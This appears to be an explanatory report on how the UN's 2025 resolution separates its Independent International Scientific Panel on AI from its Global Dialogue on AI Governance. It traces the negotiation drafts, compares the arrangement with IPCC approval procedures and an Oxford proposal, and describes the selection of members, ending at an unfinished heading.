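# How the UN Separates Its Scientific Panel on AI from Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance

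## What the two bodies are and why they were created together

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created two bodies for artificial intelligence (AI). The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) is a group of 40 experts who assess the evidence on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how countries should govern AI. The Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue. Neither body can make or enforce rules, and neither deals with military uses of AI.

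All 193 UN member states have one vote each in the General Assembly. Its resolutions on subjects like AI do not bind states as a treaty would, but the Assembly can use them to set up new bodies and fix their terms. António Guterres, who has been Secretary-General since 2017 and heads the UN's permanent staff, proposed the Panel's members, and the Assembly appointed them. The members then elected two of their own to lead the Panel (the Panel Co-Chairs). Each year, the President of the General Assembly appoints two government representatives to run the Dialogue (the Dialogue Co-Chairs).

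The UN General Assembly established both bodies in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (the 2025 resolution).

### Where the idea came from

In October 2023 Guterres convened a temporary High-level Advisory Body on AI. According to the UN, its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in their personal capacity. The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in 2024.

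The Advisory Body described two gaps. Companies with expensive AI laboratories know far more about the technology than most governments do, and most governments have no part in discussions of the rules. The Advisory Body looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including those of the G7 and the Council of Europe, and found that seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none.

The Advisory Body recommended a remedy for each gap. An independent scientific panel would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, along with quarterly digests and special reports on new risks. A twice-yearly policy dialogue would let governments and others compare their approaches, share information about serious AI incidents and discuss the panel's reports. The Advisory Body wanted the panel to be independent above all in its findings and conclusions,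 but expected its yearly survey of risks to help set the dialogue's agenda. It compared the panel and dialogue to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science, and the UN climate conference, where governments negotiate, but said no existing scientific body suited AI well enough to copy.

Member states promised to create both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024. *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, a page by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, reproduces their commitment to establish a panel "with balanced geographic representation" and to start a dialogue involving governments and other participants. Costa Rica and Spain then led several months of negotiations on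 the details. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* lists a first draft and four revisions between March and July 2025.

The Assembly kept the Advisory Body's idea of pairing the two bodies but scaled back the proposal. The Dialogue meets once a year instead of twice, and the Panel writes shorter papers (thematic briefs) when it sees a need rather than every quarter. The 2025 resolution also strengthened the link between the two by making the presentation of the Panel's annual report a fixed part of every Dialogue, whereas the Advisory Body would have had the dialogue discuss the panel's reports "as appropriate".

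### The problem that the pairing is meant to solve

Governments tend to ignore science they had no part in, while the public, and often other governments, tend to distrust science that governments have shaped. Anyone designing a scientific body for the UN has to deal with both problems, and fixing one can make the other worse.

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, gave the problem its usual vocabulary. They argued that people act on scientific information only if they judge it adequate on three counts:

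- credibility: the information meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy, and its sources seem trustworthy
- legitimacy: the process that produced it is unbiased and fair, and took account of the values, concerns and circumstances of the people affected
- relevance (their word is "salience"): the information bears on a choice that the user actually faces, and arrives in time and at the right level of detail.

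Each audience judges all three for itself, so one government may find a report credible while another doubts it. Cash and colleagues observed that, because few users can check the science themselves, people judge its credibility by who took part, which organisation was involved and whether particular interests seem to have decided the result. This matters for AI because many governments cannot test the most advanced systems.

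#### Example: the surgeon and the patient

A patient asks a surgeon whether to have a knee operation. The surgeon says that of ten people like her, eight walk without pain a year later, one is no better and one is worse, and adds that few studies cover patients over 70. This answer is an assessment, which describes what the evidence shows, how strong it is and where experts disagree. The patient then makes the decision by weighing the odds against her job, her savings and her fear of hospitals.

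A patient considering knee surgery has little use for the odds on a different operation (relevance). She will doubt the figures if the clinic pays the surgeon a bonus for each operation (credibility). She may walk out if the surgeon never asked what she needs the knee for (legitimacy).

The UN's 193 member states are trying to decide together how to govern AI. They negotiate over wording or commitments that others will hold them to, and the Scientific Panel's findings are only one of the things they bargain with.

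#### Why the three qualities conflict

Cash and colleagues found that improving one quality often damages another. If officials help frame the questions, the answers are more likely to be useful to them, but outsiders may conclude that politics has biased the science. Scientists who work apart from officials look more independent but may spend years on questions no official has asked. Wider participation makes the process fairer but can shift the subject away from what a particular audience needs to know.

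Doing well on two counts does not make up for failing on the third. Cash and colleagues cited the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a scientific report that the parties to the UN's biodiversity treaty largely ignored because it did not address their questions. In its early years, the IPCC lacked legitimacy among participants from developing countries, who objected that the process had too few scientists and perspectives from their part of the world.

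The working paper draws on water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a journal article that followed, also concluded that efforts to link science to action work better when they strengthen all three qualities at once. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later study of how scientists communicate about eruptions, the 2003 article rests on more than 30 case studies. But these cases are environmental and agricultural, and they explain past failures better than they predict whether a new body will succeed. Another difficulty is that, unlike with climate, private companies hold much of the crucial data on AI.

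#### How much part governments should have

People who agree on this problem still disagree about how to solve it. While states were still negotiating the Compact, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues advised the UN in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024) to involve governments deeply, much as the IPCC does, where governments must approve the summary line by line before publication. They argued that scientific rigour alone would not win political acceptance and that the work of reaching agreement is valuable in itself. They acknowledged that such a process is slow and that political interests can dilute the findings, so they also wanted a narrower, faster report led by independent scientists outside the UN process. They warned that a purely scientist-led report under the UN might have the drawbacks of both arrangements.

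The General Assembly chose something closer to what they had warned against. The Panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", according to the UN's *FAQ* on the Panel. Governments do not take part in drafting the report. Instead, they have their own meeting, the Dialogue, where they discuss the finished report. They can also give their views when the Panel Co-Chairs brief the Assembly, up to twice a year.

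Whether that is enough depends on why governments accept a scientific finding. Pouget and colleagues' argument implies that they accept it because they helped to word it, in which case the Panel's reports will be easy to set aside. But the Panel has the better design if governments accept a finding because no rival government could have tampered with it. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. Oweke argued that institutions lose their authority when they lose the balance between the two.

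### Who draws the line between science and politics

The surgeon can tell a patient that "nine in ten survive" or that "one in ten dies." These are the same fact, but patients hear them differently. Which outcomes to count, and over how many years, depends partly on medicine and partly on the patient's values. An expert panel on AI faces such choices in every chapter it writes.

Sociologists use the term "boundary work" for the effort people put into drawing and defending a line between science and other activities. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) introduced the term. Gieryn studied how scientists mark this line in public, whereas philosophers had long looked for a feature that sets science apart, such as the possibility of proving a theory false. In one of his cases, John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science,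 presented science as practical and empirical when contrasting it with religion, but stressed its theoretical side when contrasting it with engineering, which had a better claim to be practical. Gieryn concluded that scientists redraw the boundary to suit the occasion, whether to gain authority and resources or to protect research from political interference.

Officials and political interest groups do this too. In *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science*, Jasanoff (1987) studied disputes in the United States over the regulation of substances that cause cancer. Officials and interest groups, as well as scientists, argued about where science stopped and policy began, because the answer settled who had the right to interpret the evidence. They even disputed technical-sounding terms such as "risk assessment", "risk management" and "peer review". In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*,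 a later summary of this work, Jasanoff maintained that the boundary does not exist in advance and that advisers and officials make it as they give and receive advice.

If Jasanoff is right, the General Assembly could not settle the boundary between science and policy by passing a resolution, because that boundary has to be maintained each time the Panel publishes and governments respond. The 2025 resolution does some of this boundary work by requiring the Panel's report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that it should help governments decide without telling them what to decide. Governments still have a reason to dismiss findings they dislike as policy, and Panel members who want action have a reason to present their recommendations as science.

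Even so, the boundary is real. Cash and colleagues treated boundaries as useful protection against political bias, but said they can become barriers if nobody manages the exchanges across them.

### Five kinds of separation

The word "separate" is too vague to test. For the Panel and the Dialogue it can mean any of five things:

- Different people. Those who write the assessment do not also bargain on behalf of a government. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, and each body has its own Co-Chairs.
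- Different tasks. The Panel states what the evidence shows and the Dialogue discusses what to do about it. The separation weakens if the Panel starts to recommend policies, or if governments start to rewrite findings.
- Different procedures. Experts should settle their text by arguing about evidence, while governments settle theirs by consent. Line-by-line approval joins the two procedures, and the Panel does without it.
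- Different timing. The Panel completes its findings before governments discuss them, so that nobody can bargain over a conclusion that is still open. A long gap has its own cost, because findings about AI go out of date quickly.
- Different paymasters. Whoever pays for the Panel's work, or employs the staff who support it, should not have a stake in the negotiations. This is the least developed of the five. Both bodies depend on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) coordinates the Panel's secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency. The UN (2026) listed the same three organisations, together with the Secretary-General's own office, as the joint secretariat of the first Dialogue.

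The Panel can succeed on one of these and fail on another. Experts who hold no government post can still depend on a government's money, and a report that no official has edited can still come out too late to be useful. The aim is also not to maximize distance from governments on every count, because a Panel that never heard from them would be well protected from them but would probably answer questions they don't have.

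### Sequence of events

- September 2024: The High-level Advisory Body on AI publishes *Governing AI for Humanity*.
- 22 September 2024: The General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact, which promises both bodies.
- 28 February 2025: Costa Rica and Spain publish a first outline of the terms for the Panel and the Dialogue.
- 26 August 2025: The General Assembly adopts the 2025 resolution without a vote.
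- 25 September 2025: The UN formally launches the Dialogue in New York, and an open call for Panel candidates begins.
- 31 October 2025: The open call closes, with more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries.
- February 2026: The General Assembly appoints the Panel's 40 members.
- 3 March 2026: The Panel meets for the first time and elects as Co-Chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.
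- 1 July 2026: The Panel releases its Preliminary Report, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).
- 6–7 July 2026: The first Dialogue takes place in Geneva under its Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN.
- 21 September 2026: The Panel issues its first thematic brief, which it announced in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).
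- 16 October 2026: The President of the General Assembly appoints Mutryce Agatha Williams and Jihoon Cha as Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue.
- 3–4 May 2027: The second Dialogue is due to take place in New York, on the dates in the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

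## Dividing the mandate between the Panel and the Dialogue

The 2025 resolution has twelve numbered paragraphs. Three set out the Panel's work and membership, five set out the Dialogue's, and four cover both bodies, including their staff, funding and renewal. The General Assembly divided the work by task rather than by subject. Both bodies can consider AI's effect on jobs, for example. The Panel can report published estimates of how many jobs AI has displaced, assess the quality of the studies and identify where they disagree. Governments at the Dialogue can compare their retraining schemes or argue about who should pay for them.

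| | The Panel | The Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI | Discuss international cooperation on AI governance; share best practices and lessons learned |
| Output | One summary report a year, and thematic briefs when the Panel thinks them necessary | A Co-Chairs' summary of each meeting |
| Limits | The report must be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive; no military AI | Up to two days a year, with no power to bind anyone; no military AI |
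| Contact with governments | Briefs the General Assembly up to twice a year and hears its views | Governments take part, with a high-level segment of their own |
| Contact with the other body | Presents its annual report at the Dialogue | Hears the report, with no set way to send questions back |

The UN General Assembly gave the Dialogue seven themes:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in countries' capacity, including access to high-performance computing
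- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- how well different countries' approaches to governing AI work together
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

The Dialogue Co-Chairs choose each year's main topics and are not limited to the listed themes. The third theme is nearly the same as the "impacts" that the Panel assesses. A government can therefore raise AI's effect on wages or minority languages at the Dialogue without going outside the Dialogue's mandate, and no rule requires it to start from the Panel's findings.

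### What the Panel may assess

The Panel works only with existing research, but negotiators had disagreed about this limit. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), in which Costa Rica and Spain collected governments' ideas in February 2025, would have let the Panel start its own research on gaps in countries' capacity and give early warning of fast-moving developments. The Group of 77 and China (2025), the bloc of 134 developing countries, wanted the Panel to be able to commission studies where knowledge was missing, particularly for developing countries. The business federation ICC (2025) asked for a clear statement that the Panel does no new research and only distils existing findings.

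The final wording is close to what ICC wanted. It spares the Panel from having to choose research topics and distribute money, both of which governments would have reason to fight over. But it also leaves the Panel unable to commission studies to fill the gaps it finds in the evidence. The European Union raised this problem in its *EU Statement* (2026), delivered when the Panel Co-Chairs briefed the General Assembly that June, and asked how the Panel would capture the effects of AI in developing countries, where data are scarcer.

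The Panel's subjects do not include governance. The Group of 77 had wanted the Panel to assess "risks, opportunities, and governance", including gaps in existing rules and areas where countries could cooperate. The Assembly settled on "opportunities, risks and impacts" and left governance to the Dialogue. This makes the division clearer, but leaves the status of a large body of research uncertain. If a country requires companies to report AI accidents, and economists then study the requirement's effects, their results are evidence about a policy. The Panel could reasonably treat them as research on the impacts of AI, though a government that dislikes such requirements would have grounds to object.

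The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a standard similar to the one in the IPCC's rules (2013), which call for summaries that are "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". The Panel's standard seems to allow slightly more. For example, the Panel could report that one kind of safety test catches more faults than another without prescribing either, but a company that sells the weaker test would be unlikely to consider that finding neutral.

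### How governments approve climate and biodiversity reports

The General Assembly's biggest choice was to keep governments from approving the Panel's text. This departs from two established models, the IPCC and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses research on nature. In both, scientists write the reports, but a plenary of all member states has the final say. In IPCC documents, "the Panel" means the assembled governments, whereas the UN's AI Panel consists of experts.

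IPCC's *Preparing Reports* and the IPCC's formal rules describe the procedure in the following order:

1. Scoping. Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau (the IPCC's elected leadership) nominate experts, who draft an outline. The governments then decide whether to have a report at all, and agree on its scope, outline, timetable and budget.
2. Choosing authors. Governments and observer organisations put forward names and the Bureau selects from them. It may also consider other experts known through their publications.
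3. Expert review. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it, normally for eight weeks.
4. Government review. The authors revise the draft and add a short summary for policymakers. Governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to comment on both. Governments comment on the summary once more when the authors have finished it.
5. Approval. Government delegates go through the summary line by line, with the authors present, until they agree on the wording.
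6. Acceptance. Governments endorse the full report as comprehensive, objective and balanced, without debating its sentences.

Governments therefore bargain over the summary and leave the wording of the chapters to the scientists. According to a factsheet from the IPCC (2024), the authors take part in the approval session to make sure that every change to the summary fits the chapters and the science. But once governments have approved a summary, the authors may have to change the chapters to match it, and the IPCC lists those changes in writing.

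IPBES works similarly. Oweke, the Group of 77's former negotiator, explained for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments in both institutions help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries. The experts remain responsible for weighing the evidence and writing the reports. Both plenaries also set the rules on matters such as conflicts of interest.

#### What approval buys

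The IPCC says it uses this procedure because line-by-line discussion makes the summary clearer and endorsement by governments gives the report authority. The second reason is stronger, because a minister whose delegates agreed to a sentence will find it awkward to dismiss that sentence at the next climate negotiation.

Evidence that this works is mostly historical. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, counted six IPCC assessment reports in 37 years and linked them to major climate policy, including the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The paper credited the IPCC's standing partly to governments' role in choosing experts and setting the scope, and partly to the scientists' independence. This history does not isolate the effect of government approval, because governments that wanted a climate agreement might have used a well-made report even without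 editing it.

Bommasani also distinguished evidence synthesis, which gathers and organises what studies have found, from consensus formation, which brings experts to a general agreement. The IPCC attempts both, and its reports use standard phrases for degrees of confidence where experts cannot agree. The General Assembly asked the Panel only for synthesis. The Panel's 40 members are not required to agree, and the resolution contains no instruction on how to report disagreement among them.

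#### What approval costs

Approval takes time, and Oweke put the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years and that of IPBES at three. Long cycles allow thorough review, but the Panel has to report every year. The IPCC's expert and government reviews together normally take at least sixteen weeks. The Panel released its Preliminary Report about seventeen weeks after its first meeting, so copying just those two rounds of review would have left it roughly a week for writing.

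Government approval also brings politics into the process, and the arguments start long before there are findings to approve. According to the Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows the negotiations, IPCC governments in 2025 disagreed about the timetable for the next set of reports and about the outline of the volume on the physical science. They discussed how the volume should treat tipping points and whether the outline should contain the word "storyline". Some asked for a separate chapter on monsoons, or for a reference to historical emissions in the part on carbon budgets. Governments argue over the outline because it largely decides what the findings will be about. For example, a report with a section on historical emissions will include findings on which countries emitted most.

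Oweke judged that approving IPCC reports has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. AI reports would probably run into the same difficulty sooner, because governments already compete over the technology. Anyone outlining such a report would have to decide, for instance, whether to include a chapter on the concentration of computing power in a few countries.

The Panel has no plenary, so it avoids these delays and governments do not help write its text. It hears governments' views when its Co-Chairs brief the General Assembly, but it does not have to act on them or explain why it set them aside.

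### From the zero draft to the final text

The Group of 77 began by calling for a "governance model akin to the IPCC" in its February statement. On 14 March 2025 it proposed a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by member states, and groups of independent scientists below them to do the work. The Group argued that only a structure with defined roles for states and scientists could balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. It did not ask for line-by-line approval in either statement, although a plenary modelled on the IPCC's would have had an obvious precedent for claiming that power.

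Five days later Costa Rica and Spain published the zero draft, the first full text of the resolution, which replaced the plenary with two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to control the research and reports. The General Assembly would elect 40 advisers, divided equally among the UN's regional groups, to contribute to them. All 60 would serve in a personal capacity, so governments could help choose members but not instruct them.

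Member states went through the zero draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025). Revision 1, published on 15 May, merged the committees into a single Panel of 40 and added a "Plenary on AI", a version of what the Group of 77 had asked for. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the Plenary would have met twice a year under the General Assembly to discuss the Panel's work, give it input and elect half of the committee that appointed its members. CADE's summary does not mention a power to approve reports.

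The proposed plenary stayed in the draft for 20 days. Member states discussed revision 1 three times, and on 4 June Costa Rica and Spain published revision 2, which replaced the plenary with a single yearly session in the General Assembly.

| Text | Governments' access to the Panel | The Panel's yearly report | Way for the Dialogue to send suggestions to the Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March 2025 | The Assembly elects 40 advisers | A synthesis of key research trends | The Dialogue Co-Chairs pass them on |
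| Revision 1, 15 May | A plenary meets twice a year and gives input | A policy-relevant summary of existing research | The Dialogue Co-Chairs pass them on |
| Revision 2, 4 June | One Assembly session a year, "to hear views" | Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive | None |
| Revision 3, 24 June | Up to two sessions a year | The same, now "evidence-based" | None |
| Revision 4, 17 July | Up to two sessions a year, with the Panel Co-Chairs | No change | None |
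| Final text, 26 August | No change | No change | None |

#### Who wanted what

Oweke explains why the plenary disappeared. Developing countries argued for a link that would let governments guide the Panel on administration and governance, and for a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel that might let governments influence the Panel.

Oweke represented one side in these talks, and the description of the link as "tenuous" fits the later stages better than the Group's opening request for a full plenary. But statements from both sides support the general picture. The United Nations' press account of the adoption, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, reports the European Union as saying that it had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first. On the same day, the Group of 77 said it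 had pressed for meaningful participation in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue and a strong intergovernmental framework. The European Union does not speak for every rich country, so these statements do not show how many others shared its view.

The word "non-prescriptive" first appeared in revision 2, the same draft that removed the plenary. One likely explanation is that governments gave up their say over the report in exchange for a promise that it would not contain instructions for them. Neither side has described the changes as a trade, but they are consistent with one, because governments have more to fear from advice they cannot edit.

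Global Partners Digital, a civil society group that campaigns for human rights in digital policy, credited revision 1 with important improvements. But by 17 June, its *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) reported serious concerns about whether the two bodies would be transparent, effective and based on human rights.

#### The link that runs one way

Revision 2 also removed a much less controversial provision, which did not return. Under the zero draft, the Dialogue Co-Chairs would have told the Panel's leaders about any suggestions from participants that were relevant to the Panel's work. The Elements Paper had contained a similar idea. The Group of 77, representing developing countries, had accepted that the Dialogue could feed the Panel's research agenda, as long as it was not required to. ICC, representing business, had welcomed the arrangement because it wanted the two bodies to work together.

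This may have been an accident of editing. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes that revision 2 gave fewer details about both bodies than earlier drafts did. The formal link now runs only from the Panel to the Dialogue. Companies and civil society groups lose most from this because they have no seat in the General Assembly, where governments can still put their suggestions to the Panel Co-Chairs.

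The European Union used that opening in June 2026, when it proposed nine subjects for thematic briefs, including the labour market, children and cybersecurity. The rules allowed the proposal, and the Panel could ignore it. But although the EU had made the Panel's independence its priority, it was informally and publicly doing some of what IPCC governments do when they set the scope of a report.

The drafters dropped a rule on timing even earlier. The Elements Paper said the Panel's reports would come out before the Dialogue. The Group of 77 thought it premature to fix this before the number of Dialogues was known, and the zero draft required only that the Panel present its findings at the Dialogue. The final text doesn't set a publication deadline either, so the Panel could comply with the resolution by releasing its report on the morning of the Dialogue, even though few delegates would have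 read it by then.

#### Adoption without a vote

The later drafts changed the Panel's position very little, though in revision 3 it gained the right to set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. Costa Rica and Spain kept trying to turn the Dialogue's discussions into a text that governments agree on. They proposed a separate resolution in revision 3 and a negotiated declaration in revision 4, and the final version has the milder "common understandings".

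The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. No member state asked for a vote, though any could have, as the United States did at the same meeting on an unrelated resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States. This shows that every government was willing to accept the text, but not that they all supported every part of it. The Group of 77 joined the consensus but warned that its flexibility did not mean it was willing to give up its core priorities. The question of how close governments should be to the Panel is therefore likely to return when the Assembly reviews both bodies.

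### The military exclusion

Neither the Elements Paper nor the numbered paragraphs of the zero draft limited the two bodies to civilian AI. The limit developed over the summer of 2025. Revision 2 referred to it only indirectly, in opening lines that described the Global Digital Compact as a set of commitments "in the non-military domain". Revision 3 applied the limit to the resolution itself, which would "not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. Revision 4 extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the UN General Assembly kept that wording.

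From revision 4 onwards, the Panel and the Dialogue could not discuss military AI. If only the resolution itself had avoided the subject, the two bodies could still have discussed it.

The limit appears in the preamble, without a definition of a military purpose. Armies and civilians often use the same AI systems, and Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) raised the question of how the two bodies would treat such dual-use technology.

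#### Example: software that finds security flaws

Suppose researchers publish tests of an AI system that finds security flaws in software. The test results would be the same whether a hospital used the system to repair its network or a criminal or military cyber unit used it to break in.

The exclusion is worded in terms of the AI's purpose, so the most natural reading lets the Panel report what the system can do and how it affects hospitals, but not what it means for warfare. The European Union seems to read the mandate this way, since the briefs it proposed include one on cybersecurity and one on malicious use by non-state actors. A stricter government could object that any finding about the system's power to attack networks "refers to" AI for military purposes. The resolution names nobody to settle such an objection.

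Excluding military AI probably made agreement easier. States guard military matters closely, and Chatham House considered military AI already too politicised for so many countries to make progress on it. But the exclusion also means the Panel's report will omit military risks, which could be a large part of the total risk from advanced AI.

### The Oxford proposal for a council of states

The most detailed proposal for an arrangement between full approval and none came from the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative on 28 April 2025, while states were still discussing the zero draft. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) recommended that a council of 40 member states oversee a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to government or industry.

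The General Assembly would elect the council for three-year terms. Each region would have three or four reserved seats, the rest would be open, and by custom the leading AI countries would always have a place. The council would approve the list of experts and, once a year, their main report. It would work as follows:

- The experts agree on a text among themselves, and that text is the starting point.
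- Any state on the council can add a footnote recording its dissent.
- The council can change the wording if two-thirds of its members agree.
- The council tries to approve the finished report by consensus. If it cannot, two-thirds are enough.

Morse and colleagues argued that the IPCC's reliance on consensus would not suit an annual report. They expected governments with a stake in the report to give it more publicity and more influence on policy. As precedents from other technical fields, they cited the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose council appoints the expert commission that oversees its technical work, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose board approves nuclear safety standards.

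#### Does the reasoning hold?

The argument about speed is sound. Under consensus, a single government can hold up a sentence for days. With 40 members, changing a sentence would take 27 votes, and a government in the minority could record its disagreement in a footnote and let the report go ahead. Footnotes are also better than softened wording because they show readers who disagreed and about what.

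The precedents from nuclear safety and aviation are weaker. A nuclear safety standard is a rule for plant operators, and a vote is a reasonable way to make rules. But a vote by 27 governments cannot improve the evidence for a finding about how often AI systems deceive their users. The aviation example concerns who appoints the experts, not who edits their work.

The proposal also gives governments more power over the science than the IPCC does in one respect. IPCC authors take part in the approval session to keep the summary true to the chapters, and a single government that sides with them can refuse to agree to a bad change. In the Oxford design, a large enough majority can "overrule" the experts, as Morse and colleagues put it, and the vote covers the whole main report. As a partial safeguard, separate working groups would publish their own reports without the council's approval, so outsiders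 could compare what the scientists wrote with what the council approved.

Richer countries would have disliked the idea, probably because the Group of 77 could have rewritten findings without their votes. The Group has 134 of the UN's 193 member states, or about 69 per cent. If the council mirrored the UN's membership, the Group would hold about 28 of the 40 seats, one more than it needed to rewrite a finding. The remaining states would hold about 12, two short of the 14 needed to block a change. Neither side would overlook this possibility, even though reserved seats and a place for the leading AI countries could shift these numbers, and 134 governments would rarely vote as one on AI.

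A less obvious weakness of two-thirds approval is that fourteen states voting together could block the report. Morse and colleagues described the experts' text as the default for adoption, but set out no procedure for years when the council approves nothing. The experts might then have to soften their findings to win the missing votes, which is the pressure the proposal was meant to limit.

The proposal does address a problem that the General Assembly left unsolved. Under the 2025 resolution, a government can send a junior diplomat to the Dialogue, listen to the presentation and do nothing more. A state on the Oxford council would have to read the report and take a position on it. Letting states record dissent in footnotes, but not amend the report, would have kept that benefit with little harm to the science, although it might also have given every government an easy way to distance itself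 from an unwelcome finding.

### What the text leaves open

Oweke described the resolution as vague on purpose, because governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles for the Panel. The Panel therefore has to write its own rules of procedure. The division of the mandate has gaps as well:

- Who chooses the questions. The Assembly fixed broad subjects, and within them the Panel decides. Governments can suggest topics but have no right to an answer.
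- Who decides whether a passage is prescriptive. The resolution provides no referee and no procedure for complaints.
- How governments can challenge a finding. They can criticise it in the Assembly or at the Dialogue, but the Panel has no duty to correct or defend it.
- How far the Panel can go in assessing policies, given that its mandate covers the impacts of AI and leaves out governance.

Most of these gaps give the Panel freedom when its work is not in dispute. But a government that wanted to discredit a report could accuse the Panel of exceeding its mandate, and nobody would have the authority to rule on the accusation. The European Union raised this difficulty in June 2026, when it asked the Panel Co-Chairs how the Panel would convey a need for action, when its findings clearly point to one, "without overstepping its mandate".

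If the Panel finds that most companies do not report serious AI incidents and that voluntary schemes have done little to change this, it can publish both findings, along with the strength of the evidence. It can add that reporting rose in countries that made it compulsory, if studies show that. But if it writes that governments should make reporting compulsory, it is recommending a measure and has exceeded its part of the mandate. A chapter that sets out the benefits of compulsory reporting but omits the costs found in the same studies has much the same effect, even if it never uses the word "should". One way to check a passage is to ask whether two governments with opposite policies could both use it.

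The Dialogue would break the division if governments bargained over whether the Panel's findings are true. Governments may reply to the Panel that they have more urgent problems, that a remedy costs too much, or that they accept a risk. They may also bring a study that the Panel missed. None of this threatens the Panel's work, because the finding stands until the Panel's experts revise it. But if the Panel reports strong evidence that companies under-report incidents, and the Co-Chairs' summary turns this into a concern of "some participants" because a delegation objected, then the delegation has edited a scientific finding. Anyone can look for such changes by comparing the Panel's report with the Co-Chairs' summary and, from 2027, with the common understandings.

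## Choosing the forty members

Governments cannot approve the Panel's text, so they influence it most by choosing who writes it. Negotiators changed the selection rules in every draft of the 2025 resolution.

In ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), seven civil society organisations and three individuals objected that the zero draft, under which the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers, put governments at the centre. They asked for safeguards against capture by companies and dominance by states. Iran wanted more state control. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) quotes its position that selection "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States".

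Revision 1 tried a compromise. Governments would have elected half of the committee that appointed the Panel, and the Secretary-General, according to CADE, would have named the other half. Revision 2 dropped the committee and asked the Secretary-General to recommend a "closed list" of 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. The final text kept this procedure without the word "closed". In the meantime, negotiators kept changing the limits on the list and the status of governments' own candidates:

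| Text | Nominations from governments | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Revision 2, 4 June 2025 | Due consideration, along with other nominations | None |
| Revision 3, 24 June | No change | At most two members of one nationality; no UN employees |
| Revision 4, 17 July | Not mentioned | At most two members of one affiliation; no UN employees |
| Final text, 26 August | Due consideration; other nominations not mentioned | At most two members of one nationality or affiliation; no UN employees |

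UN General Assembly negotiators had removed the special mention of government nominations by July, but it was back less than six weeks later. The reference to other nominations did not return, so the resolution does not require the same consideration for candidates put forward by universities or scientific societies. It does not define "due consideration", but on a plain reading, the Secretary-General must consider a government's candidate and need not choose that person.

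### The open call

The UN accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Its *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) required applicants to complete an online form and email a CV of no more than three pages, in English. The call asked for expertise in AI, in its uses in areas such as health and engineering, or in related fields, including ethics, international law and public policy. It therefore invited governance specialists to apply, although the Panel's mandate excludes governance. Members serve for three years without pay.

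An open call lets in people their own governments would not have nominated. The UN received about 65 applications for each seat. But the conditions favour researchers who work in English and whose employers will give them time for unpaid meetings and drafting. The civil society groups had warned that experts would be reluctant to work for free unless the Panel was truly independent.

At least one government added its own screening step. An instruction published by the University of Jijel (2025) in Algeria asked each regional conference of universities for at least seven applications by 20 October, and asked the national research directorate for ten. The higher education ministry would then validate the candidates before they applied to the UN. The University of Setif's *Call for Applications* (2025) also mentions this "national validation step". No Algerian is on the Panel, but the case shows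 why applications from over 140 countries are weak evidence that researchers in all of them could apply freely.

### The Secretary-General's list

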